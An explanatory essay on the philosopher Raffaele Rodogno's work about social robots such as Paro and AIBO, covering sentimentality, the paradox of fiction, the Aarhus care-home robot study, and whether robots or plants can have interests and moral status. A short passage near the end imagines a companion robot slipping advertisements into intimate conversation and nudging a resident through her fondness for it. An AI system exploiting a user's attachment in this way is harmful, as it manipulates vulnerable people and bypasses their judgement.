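# Raffaele Rodogno on social robots, emotional attachment and moral status

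## Who Rodogno is and the two questions about robots

Raffaele Rodogno is a moral philosopher who writes about well-being, the emotions and the ethics of social robots. Social robots are designed to interact with people roughly as another person or a pet would, and some people grow fond of them. Rodogno has asked whether there is anything wrong with that fondness, and whether people could ever wrong a robot. Rodogno came to both questions after a decade of work on well-being and on which emotions deserve their bad reputation.

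### From well-being to robots

Rodogno first trained in social science, taking an MA at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in 1996, according to the biography on Aarhus University's conference page *Who Is Afraid of Robotic Nudges?*. Rodogno then completed a doctorate in philosophy at St Andrews in 2003. The thesis, *The role of well-being in ethics*, responds to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument in *What We Owe to Each Other* that well-being matters much less in ethics than people tend to assume. In the abstract, on the online directory PhilPeople, Rodogno divides Scanlon's argument into three claims: that the concept of well-being plays very little role in an agent's own thinking, that no unified theory of well-being can be given, and that welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value, is false. Against the first claim, Rodogno argues that the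 concept plays an important part in a rational agent's thinking, both in explaining and in justifying.

Many people hold that well-being matters morally because it matters to the individual whose well-being it is. In *On the Importance of Well-being*, Rodogno (2008) points out that this reason is in doubt if Scanlon is right about how little people think about their own well-being when they deliberate. It is natural to ask next what it takes for something to matter to an individual, and which things are individuals of the right sort, a question that also applies to robots. In a 2010 paper on interests, Rodogno argued that some creatures without feelings are among them.

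The other half of Rodogno's early work is about emotions with a bad reputation. With Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, he wrote *In Defense of Shame* (2011), a book about the widespread view in philosophy, psychology and anthropology that shame is superficial and morally suspect. He also wrote articles on shame and guilt in criminal punishment and in restorative justice, where offenders and victims meet face to face. A 2016 paper, *Autism and the good life*, connects the two halves of his career. It starts from the claims that interventions to change autistic people's behaviour are justified only if they benefit those people, and that it is far from clear what "benefit" means here. Judging whether a robot is good for a person with dementia raises much the same difficulty, because the person judging and the person living the life may be very different.

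Rodogno's first paper on robots was *Social Robots and Sentimentality*, a four-page piece from 2014 that the computer science bibliography dblp lists in that year's Robophilosophy conference proceedings. A full article on the same theme came out in 2016, along with a chapter called *Robots and the Limits of Morality*. In 2019, Rodogno and the Aarhus philosopher Johanna Seibt published a paper on what we can learn about emotions from social robots. In 2020, Rodogno wrote about robots that nudge, meaning they steer people's choices without forcing them. He argued that liberalism has no single answer on whether to permit this, because the answer depends on how one understands autonomy and how much political weight one gives it. Only three of his two dozen or so works on PhilPeople are about robots.

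Rodogno appears to have moved from Aarhus to Lausanne, though online profiles disagree about the current post. Aarhus University's *Raffaele Rodogno*, a staff page last revised in January 2024, lists Rodogno as an associate professor of philosophy. By that December Rodogno was giving a talk in Geneva as a member of the University of Lausanne's philosophy section and of the humanities programme at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The announcement, the Institut Éthique Histoire Humanités' *Interactions humain-robot* (2024), has the subtitle "where is the fiction?", so Rodogno was still interested in robots after the move. The same institute's *Le malheur chez les personnes sur le spectre autiste* (2026), an April 2026 notice for a talk on unhappiness among autistic people, gives the post as associate professor at Lausanne and EPFL. As of August 2026, Aarhus University's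 *Our Team*, the robophilosophy group's staff list, no longer includes Rodogno.

### The Aarhus group and the care-home robot

Rodogno wrote most of the robot papers at Aarhus, alongside a group working on robophilosophy. Aarhus University's *About us* defines this as "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics". The "for" is distinctive because the group wants philosophers involved while engineers are still deciding what to build. Seibt founded and directs the unit, which has 11 local and 18 associated researchers according to *Johanna Seibt*, a speaker profile from TU Wien. From 2016 to 2021 the Carlsberg Foundation funded a large project there to develop a method called Integrative Social Robotics, and Rodogno was among the contributors.

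The method starts from a complaint. Nobody has a good theory of what happens between people and social robots, so nobody can judge what the robots do to well-being, so regulators have nothing to go on. The long-term studies that might help are themselves against existing rules. Seibt's response is to let ethical values lead the design from the first day, under five principles:

- The thing to design is an interaction between people and a robot, and the robot is only a means to it.
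- Every relevant discipline takes part from beginning to end.
- The team describes each interaction from the first-, second- and third-person perspective.
- The team keeps adjusting the interaction to its setting.
- Values come before usefulness, and robots "may only do what humans should but cannot do".

The last clause is the non-replacement maxim. A rescue robot that goes into an unstable building would satisfy it.

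Fischer, Seibt, Rodogno and five colleagues tried a light version of the method on a robot for a care home in Køge, Denmark (*Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, 2020). The robot was to carry laundry and rubbish, serve drinks, and guide residents to meals. Fieldwork changed the plan before any philosopher commented. The robot was meant to bring water to people at risk of dehydration, but an observer who spent 24 hours in the home found that none of the residents drank water, and that the carers knew what each resident liked to drink and from which cup. The robot's job became serving coffee between meals, so that residents would stay together instead of returning to their rooms.

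Rodogno argued that care in a nursing home is one practice rather than a list of separate jobs, and that a robot might disturb it. Helping someone out of bed or to the lunch table builds a bond between carer and resident, and that bond affects how the rest of the care goes. A robot that takes over the walk to lunch could therefore weaken the bond and make the other care worse. Rodogno also led the discussion of fairness. A resident who is collected by a robot while a human being collects her neighbour may feel like a second-class resident, and the authors suggest that everyone could take turns with both. These points came out of a workshop in Vienna and written replies afterwards, and nobody had measured how residents would feel. The authors say that someone needs to find out whether perceived unfairness is a problem in practice.

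The team concluded that all three jobs appear to break the non-replacement maxim, since staff already do them. The reason for handing them to robots was largely financial. In a home of about 50 residents, the tasks take about 31 hours of staff time a day, and the team estimated savings of over a million kroner a year. But they allowed that if there are too few carers and politics rules out hiring from abroad, then perhaps humans "cannot" do the work in a practical sense. A maxim this flexible is a weak test, which Fischer and colleagues more or less accept, describing it as an invitation to deliberate.

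The study is only about the robot's effects on people. It does not cover whether anything could matter to the robot, and asking that question requires a few more terms.

### An adult, a dog and a vacuum cleaner

Nyholm and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that a robot is usually defined as a machine with a body, sensors that detect its surroundings, and moving parts with which it responds to perform some task. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around furniture, is a robot by this definition, but it is not a social robot because nobody designed it to interact with people in an interpersonal way.

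A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. An ordinary adult is a moral agent, but a dog is not, because although we may scold it for stealing food, we don't seriously think it did something immoral. A dog is still a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog, whether or not its owner is upset. In other words, the dog has moral status, which Rodogno also calls moral standing, and counts morally for its own sake. An ordinary adult is both an agent and a patient, while a vacuum cleaner seems to be neither. Kicking it may wrong its owner, but it doesn't seem to wrong the machine.

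One common explanation of the difference between the dog and the vacuum cleaner is that things can go well or badly for the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to what is merely useful for getting something else. An interest is a stake in whatever makes one's existence go better or worse, which differs from the everyday sense of having an interest in stamps. An adult has an interest in clean drinking water even if she has never thought about it, and a dog has an interest in exercise even while it is asleep. A new filter makes the vacuum cleaner run better, but it is hard to see for whom this is better, other than its owner. Rodogno's 2010 paper and the 2016 chapter are about whether this is right and whether it would hold for every machine.

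### The resident and the seal

Suppose a woman in a care home spends her afternoons with Paro on her lap. Paro is a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to handling in a way some people find soothing. She strokes it, tells it about her morning, and says goodnight to it before supper. If asked, she says that of course it is a machine.

A visiting relative might be uneasy on her behalf and wonder whether she is doing something wrong, or at least a little foolish. The fault is usually called sentimentality, and Rodogno largely defends people like her against the charge. Even if she is blameless, she may be losing something. Nyholm and colleagues describe a worry, shared by several writers on care robots, that machines like this will reduce the human contact old people need to ward off stress and mental decline. Rodogno's own remaining worry in the 2016 article is the loss of "valuable,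 self-defining forms of life".

How bad any such loss would be depends on what well-being is, which philosophers disagree about. If well-being is pleasure, and the afternoons with Paro are the most pleasant part of her day, then they are good for her unless they replace something more pleasant. If well-being is getting what one wants, it depends on whether she wants a companion that cares about her or just something warm to hold. And if some things, such as friendship, are good for people whatever they feel or want, she could be content and still be missing one of them. So people who agree on all the facts about her afternoons could still disagree about whether she is worse off.

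A separate question is whether Paro itself is a moral patient, meaning something that can be wronged. If a carer throws the seal against a wall at the end of a bad shift, the carer wrongs the woman, who is upset, and probably the home, which has to buy another seal. The carer also wrongs Paro only if Paro is a moral patient. We could ask whether it is one even if it were still in its box and nobody had ever loved it.

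Whether Paro can be wronged is a separate question from whether the woman's affection for it is a mistake. People love houses and old boats, which nobody can wrong, and we do not usually think that they have done anything bad or that their lives are poorer for it. A child's love for a teddy bear is innocent, but it does not give the bear interests. Affection can also be misguided when its object does have moral status. An owner who feeds a dog cake because it looks so grateful is being sentimental, and the cake is bad for the dog. So even if Paro could be wronged, we would not yet know whether the woman's way of loving it was a good one, or whether she was missing the company of her daughter.

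The two questions are still connected. People are uneasy about robot pets partly because, as Rodogno writes in the abstract of the 2016 article, they do not seem "to be deserving of these responses". If Paro did have moral status, that complaint would lose much of its force, though the worry about human contact would remain. The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh hold that moral status depends on how we relate to a thing and not on its features alone. On their view, the stroking and the goodnights might affect what Paro is owed, but they would still have to ask separately whether the afternoons are good for her.

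## Is affection for a robot sentimental?

The charge of sentimentality that Rodogno answers began with AIBO, a robot dog that Sony was selling in the early 2000s. AIBO could wag its tail, change the colour of its eyes and display six "emotions", and Sony's publicity called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to the idea, taken up by a number of robot researchers, that such machines could keep lonely old people company. He had no objection to AIBO as a toy. Russell Blackford replied to Sparrow in 2012, and Rodogno joined the argument with the papers of 2014 and 2016.

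### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow begins with the claim that AIBO has no experiences, and he expects the same of its successors for the foreseeable future. Most of the good of having a pet depends on the pet having experiences. A dog can keep someone company on a walk because the dog experiences the walk too. Its owner can be kind to it because it gets hungry, whereas nobody can be kind to a rock. A robot provides only an imitation of these benefits.

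Sparrow rejects the obvious reply that the imitation may be enough. Even if a lonely man comes to love his AIBO and looks forward to seeing it, Sparrow thinks those feelings have no value, because feelings of this kind get their value from the relationship they belong to, and the relationship needs a suitable object. We don't say of someone who falls in love with a horse that at least they have known romantic love. In Sparrow's view, a robot merits whatever one might feel for a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee, and anything beyond that is "morally deplorable sentimentality".

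Sparrow also objects that affection for a robot rests on a delusion. People love their pets in the belief that the pets love them back. Sparrow accepts that AIBO's owners know it is a machine, but if they sincerely report loving it as they would love a dog, he concludes that they must hold mistaken beliefs "at a subconscious level". He argues that we have a duty to ourselves to see the world as it is. The duty is weak, and some self-deception may even do us good, but it applies when a delusion leads us to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.

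Sparrow says it would be over-dramatic to call the owners unethical. He blames the companies if they intend people to form these attachments or can foresee that they will. He compares the robots to a virtual reality machine that gives our grandparents dances and skiing trips while they lie in a drab room in a nursing home. He thinks few people would find that acceptable, even if the grandparents had agreed to it.

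Sparrow complains both that the owner believes something false and that a robot is the wrong sort of thing to love, whatever the owner believes. The evidence that owners hold this false belief is rather weak, since they deny it and Sparrow infers it from their feelings alone. That inference works only if nobody could feel that way about a robot without believing that it had feelings too. Philosophers of art have argued about a very similar claim for some fifty years.

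### Crying over Anna Karenina

Readers cry over Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, while knowing that she never existed. The paradox of fiction is the puzzle of how they can do this. Kusano (草野, 2022), in *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, a Japanese paper on treating social robots as fiction, sets it out as three statements. Each looks true, but they can't all be:

1. Readers feel emotions for fictional characters.
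2. Nobody can feel an emotion for something without believing that it exists.
3. Readers do not believe that fictional characters exist.

Philosophers have tried giving up each of these claims. Kendall Walton gives up the claim that readers feel emotions for characters. He thinks a reader plays a game of make-believe with the book as a prop, and that what she feels for Anna is a "quasi-emotion" rather than real pity. Others say that readers suspend their disbelief and so believe in Anna for a while. This view is unpopular, since hardly anyone watching a film decides to suspend disbelief, and most children past a certain age can easily tell a story from real life.

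The remaining option is to deny that emotion needs belief. On one view, the thought of Anna's suffering is enough to produce real pity, but without the beliefs that would normally accompany it, which is why readers don't try to save her. On another, the pity is real but irrational, like fury at a wardrobe after stubbing a toe on it. Kusano places Rodogno with those who hold the first view, and reports that he calls the reader's state a "non-serious cognitive mode".

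Rodogno needs something like this answer. On Walton's answer, the woman in the care home would not be deluded either, but only because she would not really be fond of Paro. The 2014 paper aims to show that emotions towards robot pets can be genuine without being sentimental. Mizukami (2020), in *Conceptual engineering for ethics of social robots*, builds on Rodogno's argument but follows Walton in treating the robot as a prop. Kusano objects that people who play make-believe know that they are playing, and it is far from obvious that robot owners think they are playing.

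In the 2014 paper, being sentimental means misrepresenting the world to indulge in certain feelings. If readers can pity Anna without believing anything false about her, then the woman can feel tender towards Paro without believing anything false about it. She isn't misrepresenting anything, so she isn't being sentimental. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) makes this its main defence against the charge of sentimentality.

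Kusano points out that the puzzle has to be changed to fit Paro, because Paro exists. People would be frightened of a robot that ran amok, and their fear wouldn't be paradoxical. The woman knows that Paro is real but doesn't believe that it has feelings. So Rodogno has to reject the claim that nobody can feel affection for a thing without believing that it has a mind.

That claim looks doubtful even if we don't appeal to fiction. Weber-Guskar (2021), in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, takes affection to be valuing a particular thing for more than its usefulness. Someone can be happy that a robot wags its tail when she comes in without holding any view about its inner life, though it makes no sense for her to be happy because the robot is happy, since it isn't. Perhaps much of what the woman feels for Paro also requires no view about its inner life. We then need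 fiction to explain only the rest, such as her saying goodnight to it.

The comparison with novels also somewhat weakens Sparrow's complaint that a robot is the wrong thing to love. By that standard, Anna is the wrong thing to pity, since she doesn't exist, but we don't call readers who pity her deplorable. Sparrow could answer that readers spend only a few evenings with Anna and don't arrange their days around her, as people do with robots.

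### A character that responds

A reader can't change what Anna does, but a robot reacts to the person using it. Weber-Guskar describes a man called Cheng, modelled on someone in the news, who lives with a hologram named Azuma. It asks how he slept and sends him messages at work, and when it breaks down for a few days he misses it badly. Weber-Guskar is broadly on Cheng's side but doubts that fiction explains his case. Reading a novel takes people out of their routine for a while, whereas Azuma is part of Cheng's daily life. Either he can't keep up that much imagining, or he can and it becomes hard to distinguish from self-delusion. Kusano has a related worry that a robot is in the room with us, while a page or screen separates us from a story.

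Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, thinks fiction can handle this, because a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. An author supplies nearly all of a character in a novel, and a child supplies nearly all of a teddy bear's character. With a robot, the designers provide the movements, noises and fur, and the owner makes up the rest. This is how people come to feel sorry for a Roomba stuck under the sofa.

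Sweeney cites a workshop in which the robot researcher Kate Darling gave groups of people small robot dinosaurs to play with, then asked them to tie up, hit and "kill" the dinosaurs. Many refused, although everyone knew that the dinosaurs' pain was simulated. One woman took out her dinosaur's battery and later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to "spare it the pain".

Sparrow might attribute her reaction to a subconscious belief. But the belief disappears as soon as she thinks about it and leaves her embarrassed, so she seems more like someone caught up in a story. She did act on her feelings, which people in a cinema hardly ever do. In that respect robots are more like children's games than novels, because the players do a great deal without being deceived.

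We can probably tell whether someone is caught up in a fiction or deluded by how they react when something goes wrong. Kusano describes a theory by the philosopher Ishida on which two capacities are at work when we watch a film. One immerses us in the story, and the other keeps track of the fact that it is a film. When a camera drifts into the shot, the second takes over and we lose our immersion. Robot owners seem to behave in the same way. They chat to the machine while it works and treat it as a machine when it doesn't, and they no more forgive a repaired robot than a repaired clock. If Paro stops moving and the woman asks for the charger, the appeal to fiction answers Sparrow's objection, but it doesn't if she asks for a vet.

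The woman's afternoons with Paro are among the easier cases. Weber-Guskar notes that imagining a robot to have feelings may be easier in a care home where a resident has it for an hour a day or an hour a week, because a session has a beginning and an end, as a film does. This defence is harder to make for a private companion robot that is always present.

### Someone who thinks the seal is alive

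A resident with dementia might believe that Paro is an animal, worry that it is cold, save it some of her fish, and ask for the vet. Kusano says that a community that believes its myths isn't enjoying fiction. The same is true of this resident, so the argument from fiction doesn't apply to her.

But she isn't sentimental either, at least on the definition in Rodogno's 2014 paper, because she made an innocent mistake rather than misrepresenting the world in order to enjoy the feelings. Sparrow's view in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* is that acting out good behaviour with a robot is morally neutral at best, but that spontaneous responses to it may be virtuous in the rare case where someone might be forgiven for mistaking it for a real animal. So her saving the fish could be a real kindness, even though nobody benefits from it.

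Whoever gave her the seal may still be open to criticism. Sparrow's complaint about manufacturers fits this case best, because she really does hold a false belief and anyone could have foreseen it. She is not an unusual customer. Fussi (2023), in *Affective Responses to Embodied Intelligence*, observes that the social robot industry often targets children, isolated old people and people with dementia, who are more likely than most to see feelings and purposes in a moving object. One robot cat on the market, described in The MIT Press Reader's *I Bought a Robot Cat for My Rabbit*, is supposed to calm people with dementia and give them something to look after.

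Rodogno's argument from fiction therefore works better for clear-headed users than for many of the people companies build these robots for. One could still argue that the comfort of a robot seal is worth the deception for a resident who is frightened every evening but calm with it on her lap. The paradox of fiction has no bearing on that argument.

### Granting the sentimentality

Rodogno doesn't rely only on the argument about fiction. Both papers also suppose that affection for robot pets is sentimental and ask what would be wrong with that. The 2014 paper allows that some of it may really be sentimental. It concludes that sentimentality isn't always wrong but can be vicious, and that when it is, the fault lies in something beyond the sentimentality itself. In 2016 Rodogno grants the sentimentality only for the sake of argument, looks for the features that would make it vicious, and concludes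 that people's relations with robot pets lack them. The two conclusions are compatible, since the earlier one is about sentimentality in general, but the later one is much bolder.

Suppose, as an example of the extra fault, that a son buys his mother a robot seal, is touched by the sight of the two of them together, and stops visiting. He misrepresents her situation because the picture pleases him, and she suffers as a result. His sentimentality is vicious because he neglects her. The mother's affection for the seal doesn't have this fault, since it doesn't lead her to neglect anyone.

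Sparrow's own account of the duty to avoid delusion supports Rodogno. If the duty is weak, and applies only when the delusion leads someone to waste herself on a worthless relationship, then a little self-deception isn't enough to show that the woman has breached it. Sparrow also has to show that her afternoons with Paro are worthless. Weber-Guskar adds that people who deceive themselves still know the truth in some way, unlike the victims of someone else's lie, and that a happy self-delusion may make for a better life than an unhappy grasp of the facts. If the woman would otherwise spend the afternoon alone, it is hard to see who would benefit from her facing the truth.

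According to Kusano, Rodogno has a similar reply to those who think that emotions about fiction are irrational. Even if they are, they do no harm when we read novels, and he sees no reason why they should with robots. Kusano answers that a reader can always correct her feelings by remembering that it is only a story, whereas someone who has never thought of a robot as fiction can't do this. This seems right, and it might be a reason to build a reminder into the robot. Weber-Guskar mentions Oliver Bendel's proposal that a companion robot should occasionally remind its user that it is a machine. But the reminder would tell the woman nothing new, and it might well distress the resident with dementia.

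### What could still go missing

Rodogno's remaining worry, about losing valuable and self-defining forms of life, has nothing to do with sentimentality. A form of life in this sense is presumably something like keeping a dog or looking after one's parents, which takes up years and becomes part of who a person is. Such a practice could die out simply because a machine is easier, even if nobody is deluded.

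Sparrow's description of pets suggests how that might happen. People build their routines around a dog's needs and become attached to it partly through the trouble it causes. They tell stories for years about the time it ate the sugar figures off a wedding cake. A robot dog doesn't need feeding, and its owner can switch it off before a holiday. That convenience is much of its appeal, but also a reason to expect less from it. Designers can program in some naughtiness, but any trouble the robot causes makes it less convenient. Rodogno made a similar point about the walk to lunch in the Danish care home.

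Weber-Guskar considers the argument that people waste their limited time and affection when they give them to robots, which don't need them. Weber-Guskar replies that nobody has a right to another person's affection, so Cheng is neglecting no duty, and that living with Azuma doesn't stop him from having friends. This is a good answer to the charge that Cheng is acting wrongly, but Rodogno's worry doesn't depend on anyone acting wrongly. Even if every family had a decent reason for sending a seal this month instead of visiting, the home would still have too few visitors.

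Whether robots replace human company is an empirical question, and some of the evidence on Paro suggests otherwise. Sweeney cites a 2019 review of Paro's use in care settings by Hung and colleagues, which reported that patients socialised more and that they and their carers were less stressed. Even Sparrow accepts that a robot pet could plausibly give people something to talk about. But findings about a robot seal that residents share in a day room are a poor guide to the effects of a robot companion on someone who lives alone with it. A form of life might also take a generation to fade, which a study of residents' moods would not detect.

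Affection also gives some power to whoever controls the robot. Kusano imagines a social robot that slips advertisements into an intimate conversation, where they would be harder to resist than ordinary ones. The same influence could nudge a resident to drink enough water. Rodogno makes the verdict on nudging robots depend on what autonomy is, and this case shows why. If autonomy means being free to refuse, a robot seal that wriggles as if pleased when the resident finishes her glass leaves her autonomy intact. If it means acting on reasons she has weighed for herself, the seal bypasses her judgement through her fondness for it, and this will work better the fonder she is.

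## What a robot would need to count morally

Sentimentality and nudging concern the robot's owner. Whether anyone could wrong the robot itself depends on whether it has interests, a subject Rodogno took up in his 2010 paper on environmental ethics.

### Interests without feelings

Many philosophers think that only sentient beings, those that can feel things such as pleasure and pain, count morally. This view, called sentientism, makes it important to know which beings are sentient. Godfrey-Smith (2023) points out in *Boundaries of Consideration* that adding insects or plants to the list, or limiting it to mammals, would have many consequences.

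Rodogno (2010) argues in *Sentientism, Wellbeing, and Environmentalism* that creatures without sentience can also have interests, and that these interests give them moral standing. An oak, for example, feels nothing as far as anyone knows, but drought is still bad for it. If the oak has interests, a neighbour has a reason not to pour acid on its roots, even if nobody would miss the tree.

This works only if some things are good for a being regardless of what it feels or wants, since an oak has neither pleasures nor wants. Rodogno's later work allows for this. In a 2014 article listed on PhilPeople, he distinguishes happiness, which is psychological, from well-being, which concerns what is good for someone, and asks how the two are related. Once we separate the two ideas, an oak might fare well even though it can't be happy.

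In *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, Attfield explains what it could mean for a tree to fare well. A living thing flourishes when it develops most of the capacities characteristic of its kind, and it can also be healthy or ill. Health doesn't depend on feelings even in humans, since a patient's health can improve or worsen while she is in a coma. This seems a good reason to think that some interests don't depend on feelings, though a sentientist could answer that the patient's health matters only because she may wake up.

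In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) argues that plants have needs but no interests. An oak needs water to survive, but a car also needs oil to run, and the moon needs not to be obliterated to go on existing. None of them has a point of view from which things could go well or badly, and DeGrazia concludes that only sentient beings have interests. The comparison with the moon is somewhat weak, because an oak does a great deal to stay in existence and the moon does nothing. But some machines also work to keep themselves running, so anyone who attributes interests to oaks on this basis will have trouble denying them to robots.

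Critics of sentientism sometimes compare it to speciesism, the prejudice in favour of one's own species. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, rejects the comparison, arguing that some non-human beings clearly have interests, while no being without consciousness clearly does. This leaves open whether unclear cases like the oak have interests. According to Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling*, many philosophers think that only conscious beings have moral standing, but the number who doubt it seems to be growing.

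If trees count, it might seem that forests and species should too. Holists in environmental ethics think they do, and hold that an ecosystem matters in its own right, beyond the animals and plants in it. Some have harshly criticized people who care mainly about individual animals. In *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic*, Jamieson (1997) recalls that J. Baird Callicott accused the animal movement of "a life-loathing philosophy" and called domestic animals "living artifacts".

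Unlike the holists, Rodogno holds that an ecosystem or a species has no interests separate from those of its members and is not a direct object of moral consideration. Its interests are a positive function of theirs, which means roughly that it does better when they do. Suppose rangers want to shoot some of the deer that are eating all the saplings in a wood. A holist can say that this would be good for the wood, but Rodogno would have to weigh the deer against the saplings and everything else that lives there. By the same reasoning, if no single robot in a care home has interests, the group has none either, however well the robots coordinate.

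### Two conditions for robots

In *Robots and the Limits of Morality*, a chapter in a 2016 collection edited by Marco Nørskov, Rodogno argues that we can't at present coherently think of robots as moral agents or moral patients. He holds that human biology and psychology limit what can be a moral norm. In his view, we can give a thing moral attention for its own sake, and so treat it as a moral patient, only if it is capable of interests that human beings can recognise. To be a moral agent, it must be able to feel a certain range of emotions.

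The condition for agents comes from a theory about moral concepts. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes Rodogno as a neo-sentimentalist, someone who explains moral concepts through the emotions that fit them. On this view, people can use the concept of wrongness correctly only if they "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which means knowing when emotions such as guilt or anger would be justified.

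Rodogno compares wrongness with redness. A blind woman with a device that identified the light frequency of whatever she touched could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But she wouldn't grasp the connection between certain colours and feeling calm or tired, because that connection depends on what the colours look like. A robot that had never felt any moral emotion would be in much the same position with wrongness. It might sort actions correctly and still fail to grasp part of what it means to call one wrong.

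Semler finds this too demanding, because it is implausible that the blind woman lacks the concept of red altogether. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might even work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of blood and fire. Semler also argues that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences, would use moral concepts just as we do.

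These are good replies, but the blind woman depends on sighted people for what she knows about blue. If everyone were blind, nobody could have told her that it is calming. Likewise, a robot without emotions might be able to use our moral concepts only because we have emotions. If so, it would struggle with a new kind of wrong that nobody had yet felt angry about. Perhaps that would make it a lesser moral agent, but it wouldn't obviously rule it out as one, since most of us also learned most of our morality from other people.

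Engineers might instead give a robot something that does the same job as guilt. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the term "machine guilt" for an internal state that makes a military robot revise its picture of the world after a mistake. Machine guilt would probably not satisfy Rodogno, who requires agents to feel the emotions.

Rodogno says that once robots meet both conditions they will be "emotive creatures capable of humanly recognizable interests", since agents need emotions and patients need such interests. Because they would also be very much like us, he thinks that deciding to make them would be almost as serious as deciding to bring human beings into the world. So his verdict is about robots that lack these features, as present ones do, and he doesn't claim that no robot could ever have them.

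The word "recognizable" could cause trouble. The test is presumably whether creatures like us could make sense of a being's interests. It can't be whether we actually recognise them, because people have often failed to recognise the interests of other people. A machine might still have interests so strange that we could never make sense of them. In *Can machines be people*, Sparrow similarly admits that some machines might have a moral standing we couldn't recognise, and leaves open whether this would be a fault in a philosophical argument.

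Basl (2014), in *Machines as moral patients we shouldn't care about (yet)*, distinguishes being permitted to do something from having an excuse for doing it. If a machine had interests that we couldn't possibly discover, we might breach a duty by ignoring them, but we would have an excuse. On Rodogno's view there seems to be no duty to breach, because human morality can't concern such a machine. In a footnote, Basl similarly allows that agents who were psychologically incapable of taking an animal's suffering into account might have no obligations to animals.

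### The oak and the vacuum cleaner

When a robot vacuum cleaner runs low on power, it returns to its charger. This looks at least as purposeful as an oak's root growing towards water. If the oak has an interest in water, it is hard to see why the vacuum cleaner has no interest in electricity.

Rodogno's two texts are consistent because the 2016 condition about emotions applies only to moral agents. An oak can be a moral patient without feeling anything, as long as human beings can recognise its interests, which gardeners do all the time. But Rodogno still needs to explain why the oak has interests and the vacuum cleaner has none, and he doesn't do so in either abstract. The answers that follow come from other writers.

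Environmental ethicists usually hold that machines have no good of their own. Kenneth Goodpaster did much to shape this debate in the 1970s. As Attfield explains, Goodpaster thought that ethics is largely about helping and not harming, so we need to know which things have a good of their own and can therefore benefit. Plants seem to qualify, but Basl lists Goodpaster among several environmental ethicists who are adamant that artefacts have no welfare.

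Attfield defends this distinction against Frederik Kaufman, who argued in 1994 that if trees have interests, machines do too. We speak of damaging and repairing a refrigerator, but of injuring and healing a living thing. Attfield thinks we do so because what is good for a refrigerator depends entirely on what people want it for, whereas a living thing has its own nature, with capacities for growth, self-maintenance, reproduction and health. On this account, charging is good for the vacuum cleaner only because somebody wants clean floors.

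Attfield makes a concession to Kaufman that weakens this answer. He agrees that if an organism exactly like an ordinary one came into being spontaneously, with no ancestors, it would have the same interests, because what matters is its nature and not its origin. But then it is unclear why a machine's origin in a factory should matter. The vacuum cleaner can't grow or reproduce, so Attfield can still exclude it, but a machine that did both and repaired itself would be much harder to exclude. *Consider the Xenobot* discusses a real borderline case, a tiny machine that scientists build out of living frog cells, which is both an artefact and alive.

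Basl thinks that either the oak and the vacuum cleaner both have interests or neither does. If an oak has interests, it is because natural selection gave its parts and processes ends. A heart, for example, is for pumping blood and not for making a rhythmic noise, because the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The parts of a machine also have ends, because somebody designed them for a purpose. Basl calls interests based on such ends "teleo interests", from the Greek word for an end.

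Basl argues that a machine's ends can be its own even if it exists to serve ours. A field of corn exists only because farmers have a use for it, but a drought would still be bad for the corn if they abandoned it. A machine's ends can also be its own even if we have to mention people's intentions to explain them. Modern dogs are as they are partly because of what early humans intended, and they still have interests. So even if Callicott was right to call domestic animals living artefacts, it wouldn't follow that nothing is good for them.

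Basl claims only that machines have such interests if plants do, not that either has them. He argues that we needn't worry about them in either case, and concludes, "You may recycle your computers with impunity." We normally use a machine for its intended purpose anyway, and when our wishes conflict with its ends, our wishes take priority as long as they are legitimate. Someone who chooses sterilisation, for example, frustrates the ends of her own reproductive organs but does nothing wrong. Basl also thinks it would be permissible for biologists to grow and then destroy a million trees if this taught them something important about the origins of plant life.

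This would solve Rodogno's problem with the vacuum cleaner, but it would make his conclusion about the oak much less interesting, because almost any legitimate human wish would outweigh the oak's moral standing. An environmentalist may well deny that curiosity justifies destroying a million trees, and Basl admits that no thought experiment will settle this without begging the question. A compromise is to let moral status come in degrees. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* sets out a pyramid in which a thing with a good of its own has at least minimal status, a sentient being has more, and a moral agent has full status. But this ranking doesn't establish whether the vacuum cleaner has a good of its own, so it doesn't help Rodogno distinguish the vacuum cleaner from the oak.

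### A machine with feelings

DeGrazia imagines a robot that has no bodily sensations but cares about its job of getting a boy to school, and is annoyed when he is late. DeGrazia counts this robot as sentient, because satisfaction is pleasant and frustration is unpleasant. It therefore has interests, and he thinks this is enough for moral status. Rodogno's condition for patients seems to give the same result, since wanting to get a child to school on time is an interest that is easy to recognise. Whether the robot would also be an agent on Rodogno's view depends on whether it could feel something like guilt towards the boy as well as annoyance.

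A machine that is conscious but doesn't care about anything is a harder case. Basl describes one that sees colours but has no reaction to them, and another that has the sensations we call painful but doesn't mind them. He argues that neither has any interests based on its mind. DeGrazia agrees that a conscious robot without feelings would lack interests. The philosopher Frances Kamm asked him about angel-like beings who feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant but prefer to follow the moral law. Stopping them would seem to be against their interests. DeGrazia replies that if they really care about following it, they will feel some frustration when they can't, and that if they feel nothing, nothing can hurt them. He holds this view tentatively, and allows unpersuaded readers to add that a conscious being with values would also count morally.

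Attfield thinks that beings who reason but care about nothing would probably have interests, because it is better for them to have true beliefs than false ones. Rodogno seems to favour this view in his 2010 paper. If an oak can have interests without consciousness, it would be strange to deny them to a conscious machine merely because it has no feelings.

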